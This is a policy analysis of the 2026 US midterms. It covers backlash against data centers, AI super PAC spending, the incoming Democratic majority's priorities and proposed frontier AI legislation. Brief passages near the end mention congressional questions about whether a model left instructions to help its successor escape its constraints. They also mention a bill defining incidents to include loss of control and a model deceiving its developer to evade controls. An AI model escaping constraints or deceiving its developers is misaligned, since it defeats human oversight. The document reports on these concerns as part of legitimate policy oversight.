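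In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that anger over AI data centers helped Democrats win. Candidates in several closely watched races campaigned against data centers and won. But the swing toward Democrats was large enough to elect many of them whatever they said about AI, so it is harder to tell whether the issue won them additional votes.

### The Texas governor's race

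Gina Hinojosa, a state representative and civil rights lawyer from Austin, beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. She is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026).

Hinojosa wanted a moratorium on new data centers until the state legislature met in January and could pass "real protections so Texans can have a seat at the table," Foxhall (2026) reported in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. Ocasio-Cortez's bill in Congress would halt construction until there are federal rules on AI itself. Hinojosa's pause was shorter, and she tied it to data centers' effects on Texans. The phrase "stay paused" in Foxhall's title implies that approvals were already on hold under Abbott. If so, the two candidates differed less in practice than Hinojosa's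 promise of a moratorium suggests.

Besides addressing data centers, Hinojosa argued that Texas's economic success had not reached every community and that state leaders were fighting ideological battles instead of dealing with everyday concerns (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). Abbott had won by more than 10 points in 2022 and led summer polls by 6 or 7 points, but Hinojosa had 56 percent of the vote on election night.

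Calvin Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, told Radcliffe before the result that voters were rejecting the Republican Party and that Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong "except to be a visible member of Team Red." Abbott had started the year with $105 million and universal name recognition, while Hinojosa had $3 million or $4 million and was little known outside her district.

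The Senate race on the same ballot supports Jillson. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, led by 20 points with 69 percent of the vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Early counts can mislead, but Talarico seems to have done at least as well as Hinojosa, and a US senator cannot block permits for a Texas data center. A general swing to the Democrats explains both results more simply than the moratorium does. The more modest but still useful lesson for other Democrats is that the moratorium did not prevent Hinojosa from winning a state where data centers bring in a lot of investment.

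### The Ohio Senate race

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, beat Jon Husted in a special election for the last two years of JD Vance's term. The governor had appointed Husted, a Republican, to the seat in January 2025. Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers," as Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

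That message suited Ohio. The state has more than 200 data centers, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more.

Brown led by 48.5 to 46.6 percent when CNN called the race with 88 percent of the vote counted. Trump had carried the state by 11.2 points two years earlier. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor was Trump's loss of popularity, which had removed the usual Republican advantage in Ohio. He also thought the race would be competitive if people voted on the economy. Brown won by emphasizing affordability, according to *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026).

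These explanations overlap with the one about data centers. Someone who blames a new data center for a higher electricity bill is angry about both AI and the cost of living, so Brown could appeal to them with either message.

AI is more likely to have decided the Ohio race than the Texas one because the Ohio race was so close. On the election-night count, Brown's lead would have disappeared if one voter in 100 had switched to Husted. A minor issue can easily move that many people, but so can gas prices, a good debate or the weather, and nobody can say which of them did.

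The Bowling Green poll also shows that opposition to data centers was only weakly linked to voting for Democrats. Brown received less than half of the vote in a state where 71 percent wanted a temporary ban. If the poll's respondents were representative of voters, at least 22 percent of voters wanted the ban but did not vote for the candidate who had campaigned hardest on the issue.

### Local votes on data centers

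Voters also decided 41 local measures in 10 states on data centers. They voted against data centers in 40 of them, Trapnell found. Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven.

The measures varied widely. Four Ohio communities (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury) banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others (Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana) banned all data centers. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory, so local officials can ignore them. One Nevada community rejected a proposal to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.

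Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring the city to hold a public vote before it approves any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of a former industrial site, according to Ballotpedia. A developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there with 11 buildings and 800 megawatts of electricity demand, 32 times the limit in the four Ohio towns. The campus can still go ahead if voters approve it.

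The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

These votes are the clearest evidence from November 3 of what people wanted done about data centers, because voters were deciding on specific proposals instead of choosing a candidate. The Janesville and Harwood measures, however, also covered other kinds of projects. The towns that voted are also not a representative sample of the country, since a town is most likely to vote on data centers when a company wants to build one nearby and opponents have organized against it. The result might have been less lopsided in places where residents are already comfortable living near one.

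The local votes don't amount to support for Democrats either, since a Republican in Ohio could vote to ban a data center and vote for Husted on the same ballot. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) reported in April that opposition to data centers often crosses party lines. By then, Maine's Democratic legislature had approved a pause on most data center construction, but Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was also calling for regulation, and the Florida legislature had passed a bill on data centers' use of water and energy.

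### What the AI industry's super PACs wanted

AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate contests, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). That was a record for the industry but only about 2 percent of all outside spending, which reached $3.69 billion according to federal filings compiled in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*.

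Most of the AI money came from two networks with opposing aims. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it set out to punish legislators who push state AI rules.

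Public First, founded a few months later to counter Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Its connection to Anthropic is less direct than the common description "Anthropic's super PAC" suggests. Amodei himself gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it went toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition keeps the company's own money out of campaigns, but its effect may be limited, because the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections when Anthropic pays for its non-election work.

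Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, which makes sense because a bill on frontier AI will probably need votes from both parties. Their spending therefore does not divide neatly along party lines. By late October, groups favorable to AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

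Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democratic commission on AI, was one of two candidates to receive more than $1 million in support from groups skeptical of AI. Her support from these groups complicates the watchdogs' complaint that the commission's leaders were too close to the industry, although some of the money for stronger safeguards came from people in the industry, such as Amodei.

Some of this spending was hard for voters to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

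### The New York primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to want him to lose, since the defeat of a well-known author of a state AI law might deter other legislators from writing one.

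Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. By either count, AI groups supplied about half of the more than $40 million in outside money. The race was the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Bores, the main target of Leading the Future, finished second to Micah Lasher. The network had spent about half as much as its rival. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so in keeping Bores out of Congress, the network helped another supporter of AI regulation get there.

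It is also unclear how much the $8.1 million affected the result. Bores lost despite getting more help than opposition from AI groups, so voters may simply have preferred Lasher. Public First's failure to win with a large financial advantage should make both networks doubt how much their spending can influence elections.

The spending may have deterred other legislators more than the result suggests. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill will notice that $8.1 million went into attacking someone who did, and may not learn the winner's position on AI. But Bores left the race with a national reputation, and he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The fight probably made AI regulation better known than Leading the Future wanted.

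### What the money bought in November

After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million left. In the end, it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

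Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." On this view, the networks stayed out of close races because their support had become embarrassing. Another explanation is that candidates who are certain to win are still somewhat grateful for money spent on them, and groups that want to lobby the next Congress may prefer that to gambling on close races in a bad year for the party that received most of their money.

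Sataua's results for four of the more competitive races show how the networks did when they took that gamble:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from pro-industry groups | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
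| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

About 5 percent of the pro-industry money in these races went to a winner, compared with about a quarter of Public First's money. The sums are small, and South Carolina accounts for most of the difference, so these figures do not show that voters preferred candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat a Republican supported by Public First.

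The South Carolina race is the best example of AI money hurting the candidate it was supposed to help. Graham received more from the industry than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat that Republicans had expected to keep. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argues that spending by the technology industry as a whole had the same effect. It is unclear whether the attack caused Graham's defeat, since she lost by 4.4 points in a year when Republicans lost in many other places they usually win.

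Super PACs can also make their records look better than they are by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI networks, said its candidates had won 92 percent of their races. But it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates. White found the same pattern in the AI super PACs, which lost no races in which their candidates were heavy favorites. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, far more than AI groups spent on anyone.

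Stan reported that Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman was right about the close races. It is too early to tell whether he was right about the safe ones, because the networks were paying for access to the next Congress, which has not met yet.

### Elon Musk's spending

Musk spent far more than either AI network. He put nearly half a billion dollars into the cycle and got almost nothing in return, according to a column by the technology writer Casey Newton, summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Musk's America PAC spent $86.7 million on general election races called by mid-November. Less than 1 percent of that, $640,000, supported a winner or opposed a loser, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, which uses federal filings.

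This money is difficult to connect to any AI policy. Election filings show which candidates a group supported or opposed but not what it hoped to get from them, and Musk's own record on AI is mixed. His company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law in April, but in September he endorsed Amodei's call for slower development.

Other major Republican funders had results similar to Musk's. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent 3 percent of its $345.1 million backing winners, and its House counterpart spent 4 percent. For the main Democratic groups, the shares were 100 percent in the Senate and 91 percent in the House. These figures mostly reflect a good year for Democrats. They are also a reason for caution in interpreting the AI networks' losses, because a group that backed Republicans in close races in 2026 was likely to lose whatever its policy interests.

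### The argument over an AI mandate

After the election, some Democrats and commentators said the party had won a mandate on AI. Newton argued that the party now had "the votes, the mandate, and the industry's call for real guardrails." Newsroom America also quotes Casar, the Progressive Caucus chair, calling the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." Franzen saw a historic result but no single Democratic mandate on AI.

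Newton presented AI as one of several causes of the victory. He wrote that voters had punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and described discontent with the White House's support for big technology companies as another powerful part of the story. His evidence, in Newsroom America's summary, consists of who won, how the local measures went and how little the industry got for its money, none of which shows why people voted as they did.

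The cost of living is the strongest rival explanation. In pre-election polls, voters named it as their most important issue far more often than AI. The experts and reporters who explained Brown's victory pointed to the economy and Trump's unpopularity. Democrats also won with very different candidates in very different places, including Kansas, where they took a Senate seat for the first time since 1932. Grocery prices and an unpopular president affect voters everywhere, so they fit these results better than data centers, which most Americans do not live beside.

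AI may still have strengthened the Democrats' case on prices, as in Ohio, and on corruption, where they could point to the industry's closeness to Trump. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, in 2025. Franzen also cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began the discussions that led to the White House accord in September and circulated language that ended up in it. Voters could be angry about billionaires writing their own rules without having an opinion about frontier models.

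The war with Iran is harder to connect to AI in this way, so the more the war influenced votes, the weaker the claim that AI did.

Exit polls and AP VoteCast, the Associated Press's large survey of voters, are the usual way to test claims like Newton's, but their usefulness depends heavily on the questions. Pollsters could ask people to choose between AI and prices, or compare how voters who cared about AI voted in 2024 and 2026. Commentators have drawn conclusions without such evidence before. After the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, Fortune (2025) wrote that the results suggested data centers had resonated with voters, but conceded that there were no exit polls yet to show whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

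Democrats can fairly say that people in dozens of communities want more control over data centers, because they voted for it. It would be a stretch to call those votes a mandate for embedded evaluators, audits or a limit on recursive self-improvement. Newton himself pointed out that AI companies can build in another state or country, and thought that restrictions on data centers would mostly "buy time."

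The election removed one argument against regulating frontier AI, because politicians who feared that the industry's money would end their careers have now seen Brown, Andrews and Hinojosa attack data centers and win. Democrats can take advantage of this without a mandate, but they need enough members who believe that voting for an AI law is safe. The November 3 results should make that easier to believe.

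### Whether campaigns changed after Obama's remarks

Data centers were a campaign issue long before Obama spoke. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centers by about 2 to 1. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, called it the first vote of its kind. A permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, was heading for an easy win in June, according to Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Local measures usually have to qualify for the November ballot well in advance, so most of the 41 had probably qualified before the fundraiser.

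Democrats may still have talked about AI more often after September 13, when the Times published Obama's remarks. The best way to find out would be to count their advertisements and debate answers about AI before and after that date. Even a sharp increase would be hard to attribute to Obama, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's appeal and Trump's reply were in the news at about the same time.

Obama's published advice was about safety, children and jobs, but Hinojosa, Brown and Andrews became known for attacking data centers, which he had not mentioned in the published part of his answer to Jeffries. Ossoff's call for inspectors in frontier AI companies came closer to Obama's advice. But candidates with a few seconds of television time will usually talk about power bills, which voters already understand, rather than inspectors, whose job nobody has yet defined.

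## The priorities of the incoming Democratic majority

Obama asked Jeffries to put together "a framework for a very public conversation" about AI once he became Speaker. Jeffries cannot act as Speaker until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. But he spent November telling voters what Democrats would do with their House majority, and neither of two long lists of his promises includes AI regulation.

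### Jeffries's first 100 days

The day after the election, Jeffries said Democrats would focus on lowering everyday costs and look for common ground with Republicans, according to *Jeffries claims mandate to address affordability after Democratic Party win* (Boggs and St. George, 2026).

By that weekend the leaders had a rough order of business. The Associated Press report *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026) said the first votes would probably be on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and on a tax subsidy for private insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act. Democrats also promised to act swiftly to stop the war with Iran and reverse some of Trump's tariffs. Bills from five working groups on the cost of living would follow. Lieu said Democrats would also take up AI and data centers, but only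 "at some point," in Freking's words.

Jeffries had settled on most of these priorities before he asked Obama about AI. In PBS's *Democrats promise a big agenda if they win control of Congress*, published before the fundraiser, he named Medicaid, the Affordable Care Act, tariffs and Iran as the pillars of his platform and called them "issues that we know unite Democrats." The extinction warnings, Obama's advice and a landslide victory did not change the opening votes.

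Jeffries made his most detailed commitments on November 25 in an interview with Ben Meiselas of MeidasTouch, a liberal media network. Meiselas read out one item at a time and asked whether House Democrats would pass it in 100 days, according to the transcript in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES ON MEIDAS TOUCH* (2026). Jeffries said yes to all of them. MeidasTouch Network (2026) listed them in this order:

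1. Pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions.
2. End Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that opened the way for super PACs.
3. Advance legislation toward universal health care.
4. Ban gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party.
5. Ban stock trading by members of Congress.
6. Raise the federal minimum wage.
7. End the Iran war.
8. Repeal Trump's tariffs.
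9. Reverse cuts to Medicaid and to SNAP, the food aid program.
10. Restore the Affordable Care Act tax credits.
11. Reform the immigration system.
12. Pass the Dream and Promise Act, which would protect many immigrants who came to the country as children.
13. Pass the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act.
14. Claw back funding for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.
15. Reform the Supreme Court.

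None of the 15 items is about AI. The second comes closest, because limits on super PACs would affect the networks that AI companies and their executives funded in the midterms.

AI's absence from the list is weaker evidence about Jeffries's priorities than it looks, because Meiselas chose the items and their order. The list therefore partly reflects what a liberal interviewer thought the audience wanted to hear, and Jeffries might well have said yes to an AI bill too if asked. MeidasTouch gave the period as "the first 100 days to one year," while *Elections Have Consequences* (Beeton, 2026) describes the same list as priorities for the first 100 days. Those end in mid-April, and 15 items, several of them very large, would be a lot to pass by then.

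Similarly, none of the 20 commitments in a second list, *The Jeffries Agenda*, is about regulating AI. They include cheaper groceries and dental coverage under Medicare. Number 14 is an investigation of Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips AI runs on. Black Power War Room, an advocacy group, compiled the list from hours of Jeffries's videos, podcasts and interviews, drawing mainly on a conference in Denver on November 13.

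AI is more likely to reach the early agenda through electricity bills. One of the five working groups covers gas and utilities, so it could take up who pays for the power that data centers use. *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, said that Democrats intended to make oversight of data centers "a central pillar of their affordability agenda." In practice, that means asking whether households are paying for power plants and transmission lines that technology companies need, which is a fair question, but answering it would not make frontier models safer.

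### Why other reports called AI a high priority

Democrats were preparing "a flood of new legislation" on AI and data centers, according to a November 6 Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Ten days later, NPR called AI regulation a big priority for the incoming Congress in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

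These reports are compatible with Freking's because they cover a different part of Congress's work. Reuters spoke to lawmakers, aides and advocates about bills that Democrats plan to introduce. Any member can introduce a bill, and thousands of bills in each Congress never get a vote. Freking wrote about the House floor, where a major bill can take up much of a week.

Committees do most of their work without using floor time. Members of the Science Committee can question AI executives in the morning and vote on Medicaid in the afternoon. An investigation doesn't need a bill, so Trump cannot veto it. AI can therefore rank high for the members who specialize in it and still come well behind health care on the Speaker's calendar.

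Technology shares fell sharply on the Thursday after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. They also worried that the industry's huge spending would not pay off, so the fall is a poor measure of how likely they thought Congress was to pass an AI law.

Senate procedure gives health care another advantage. Beeton writes that Democrats will probably restore the insurance subsidies and reverse the Medicaid cuts through budget reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who will chair the Senate Budget Committee, said work on the bill would start in January and that he expected it to come together in March or April. Senate rules largely confine reconciliation to taxes and spending, so Democrats might be able to include Warren's or Casar's AI tax, but a requirement to test frontier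 models would almost certainly need 60 votes.

### The Senate leaders' plans

Schumer, who is about to become majority leader, has been a little more specific about AI than Jeffries. At an event in Washington two days after the election, he said protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities in 2027. The plans for independent tests of AI models in the Reuters story came instead from Lori Trahan's office in the House.

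The Senate will also have new members who campaigned on AI oversight. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a seat in Michigan, called for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. But new senators have little say over the schedule, and Schumer's early statements were about restoring the health care subsidies. He told the New York Times he was getting "initial signs" of Republican interest in doing so.

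### Committees with power over AI

Several House committees share responsibility for AI. Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025) treated Energy and Commerce, Science and Judiciary as central to technology policy. Oversight can investigate almost anything in the federal government, while Intelligence and Foreign Affairs handle security issues, including AI chip exports.

The senior Democrat on a committee usually, but not automatically, becomes its chair when the party wins a majority. Lofgren was still seeking the Science post in early November. *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) described Robert Garcia of California as "poised" to lead Oversight.

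| Committee | Senior Democrat | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Writes much of the law on technology and energy; Pallone is an ex officio member of the Democratic AI commission |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | Promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Shares responsibility for technology policy; Jeffries has named Raskin to work on corruption |
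| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | Objected to Trump's role in a decision by Nvidia's board |
| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | Will help lead the Nvidia investigation |
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | Will help lead the Nvidia investigation |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Wants Nvidia to answer questions about export controls |

In December 2025, Warren also wrote to several big technology companies about data centers, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. As chair, she could ask them the same questions at a hearing.

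### The Nvidia investigation

Jeffries's firmest commitment on AI is to investigate Nvidia. On November 23 the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive while Congress was looking into its compliance with US export controls. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a running tracker of what lawmakers say they will investigate. Himes and Meeks will lead the House inquiry and use subpoenas if needed. Schumer also pledged to use Democrats' "full power" to investigate.

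Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey said Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent should testify under oath before the Banking Committee. Warren asked which senior officials had supported Huang's return and what they had told the company.

Some Republicans were asking similar questions. Senator John Curtis of Utah wanted to know who in the government had "weighed in," and Republican-led House committees had already scheduled an interview with Huang for December 1. A bipartisan inquiry is harder for the White House to dismiss as a Democratic attack.

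The Nvidia case concerns AI but has little to do with the plans Obama described. Investigators will ask whether a chip company broke export rules and whether officials protected it. They could uncover serious wrongdoing without learning anything about how OpenAI tests a model before release, how chatbots affect children or which workers will lose their jobs.

### Plans to question the AI companies

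Democrats have been trying to question AI developers for months. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only Johnson could arrange that. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend.

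From January, Democratic committee chairs can repeat these requests and back them with subpoenas. Casar said in the week of the election that AI executives should testify under oath. He leads the Progressive Caucus, which has no subpoena power, so he will need a committee chair to agree to call them.

*Where do we go from here*, the law firm King & Spalding's forecast of congressional investigations, suggested that Democrats might also look into electricity costs, mental health, child safety, deepfakes and the industry's private dealings with the White House. These topics are closer to Obama's list, particularly on children. However, the forecast comes from lawyers for companies that might face such inquiries, and it does not commit Democrats to pursuing them.

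AI oversight will also have to compete with other investigations for investigators' time. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) named the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the Iran war and Trump's business interests as likely targets. Garcia's message on election night was "LAWYER UP," and other Democrats promised to subpoena officials who had run Trump's immigration crackdown. Committees have a limited number of lawyers and hearing days, so these investigations would leave fewer for AI companies such as OpenAI.

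### Obama's framework for a public conversation

Democrats have started or planned several parts of what Obama asked for. The House Democratic commission on AI is due to give Jeffries its policy framework by the end of the year. In November, Lieu was working with other lawmakers on a document of priorities for Jeffries to consider, which is probably the same framework. Lieu also told Freking, "We will hold public hearings on AI."

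The commission is a poor match for Obama's idea because its members have mostly consulted experts and organized interests, and the public has had no obvious way to take part.

Lieu's promise of hearings comes closer. He gave no dates or subjects, and he did not say whether any would take place outside Washington. Field hearings would suit Obama's purpose well. A committee could hear from paralegals and junior programmers in one city and from teachers in another, which would also help answer Obama's question about where job losses will hit. Hearings in Washington with five chief executives would get more attention, but they tend to produce short clips of lawmakers scolding witnesses.

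Jeffries's role is still the largest gap. Obama asked him personally, presumably because a Speaker can get coverage that Lieu cannot. Jeffries called for a slowdown in September and promised an investigation of Nvidia in November, but he has mostly discussed AI in response to that week's news. If Lieu's document is ready on time, Jeffries could publish it in January, announce a schedule of hearings and satisfy most of Obama's request without holding a vote. If he treats the document as private advice, Democrats will have a framework but no public conversation about AI.

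### The case for starting with health care

Democrats face a deadline on health care that they don't face on AI legislation. New work requirements for Medicaid take effect on January 1, two days before Democrats take over. As many as 10.1 million people could lose coverage as a result, according to an independent analysis Beeton cites. The administration has offered states a six-month delay. Medicaid enrollment had already fallen by about 5 million since July 2025, though some of the biggest changes had yet to start.

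Democrats agree on reversing specific cuts and restoring a subsidy that Congress has debated before. A bill to extend the subsidy passed the House in the current Congress with some Republican votes. Democrats have not agreed on what to do about AI, so a leader who made it the new majority's first priority would risk starting with a public fight within the party.

Voters also ranked the cost of living far above AI. If Democrats won by campaigning on prices and then spent their first month on superintelligence, they would seem to be ignoring voters' priorities.

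The weak point in this argument is that Trump can veto the health care bills too. On election night, he posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee told Freking that it would be "perfectly fine" for Trump to block a united Democratic Congress, because that would set Democrats up for another big win in 2028. If the early votes are partly meant to show voters what Democrats would do with the presidency, an AI bill could do that too, and it would fit Obama's advice to the 2028 candidates.

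### The case for acting on AI now

Democrats made the case for urgency in September, when 107 House members asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI. In January, Jeffries will control the House calendar. AI systems have not become less capable since September, so Democrats will need a good reason to take up tariffs and the minimum wage first.

In his September warning about a swarm of AI agents, Amodei also gave a rough date, between March and September 2027. Kaine expects the health care bill to come together around March. Amodei may be wrong, and he runs a company with an interest in how Congress responds. But if he is even roughly right, a majority that doesn't take up AI until the summer may be reacting to a disaster.

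Some people in Washington think Congress won't pass AI oversight legislation without a disaster. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Because Congress writes bad laws when it has to rush, that is a reason to prepare legislation early.

The public would probably support an early start on AI oversight. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Few of these voters are likely to object to a hearing, though they may still care more about their insurance premiums.

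Jeffries has good reasons to give health care the first floor votes, but AI hearings can go ahead at the same time because they need only a committee room and a willing chair. The House's bipartisan task force on AI issued its report too late for the Congress that created it to act. If committees start in January, they could have a bill ready for the floor soon after the health care package is finished. If they wait until autumn, they will be trying to finish the bill as the presidential primaries begin.

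## The bills that would regulate frontier AI

Obama told the people who will run for president in 2028 to have "a very clear plan" for AI, and members of Congress had drafted several by early December 2026. Three bills could supply the safety part of a plan: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, California Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a House Republican. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence. All these proposals will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

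In *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that the three safety bills share a structure. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and whether its developer needs permission to release it.

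### How the bills came to leave state laws alone

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte that the House Democratic commission rejected in June. That draft covered many subjects besides frontier models, including fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

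In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft "the best federal frontier AI safety framework yet proposed" but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. Many Democrats could accept its safety rules but not the loss of those state laws.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which kept its core provisions on frontier AI. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress, as the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The bill would have barred states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits or incident reports for frontier models, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. States would generally have kept their power over how people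 deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

Senate negotiators were moving in a similar direction in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws.

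By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, but Trahan says they are still talking. The July sponsors had presented their bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so dropping the override of state laws probably removed one of Obernolte's main reasons for supporting the bill.

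### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte said the July bill focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models." Larger developers would have had more duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These included keeping a plan for managing risks, hiring independent auditors, reporting serious incidents and publishing model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

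A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the private organizations that check the companies. The official would have 180 days to propose or finish several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for the companies' safety plans, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of the July version.

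Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. A similar law for restaurants would require a hygiene plan and an inspector to confirm that the restaurant followed it, but would not specify how cold the refrigerator had to be. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can write standards, but it also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

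The July bill defined a "critical safety incident" more precisely than the June draft. The definition covered theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also covered a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which the June draft had left out.

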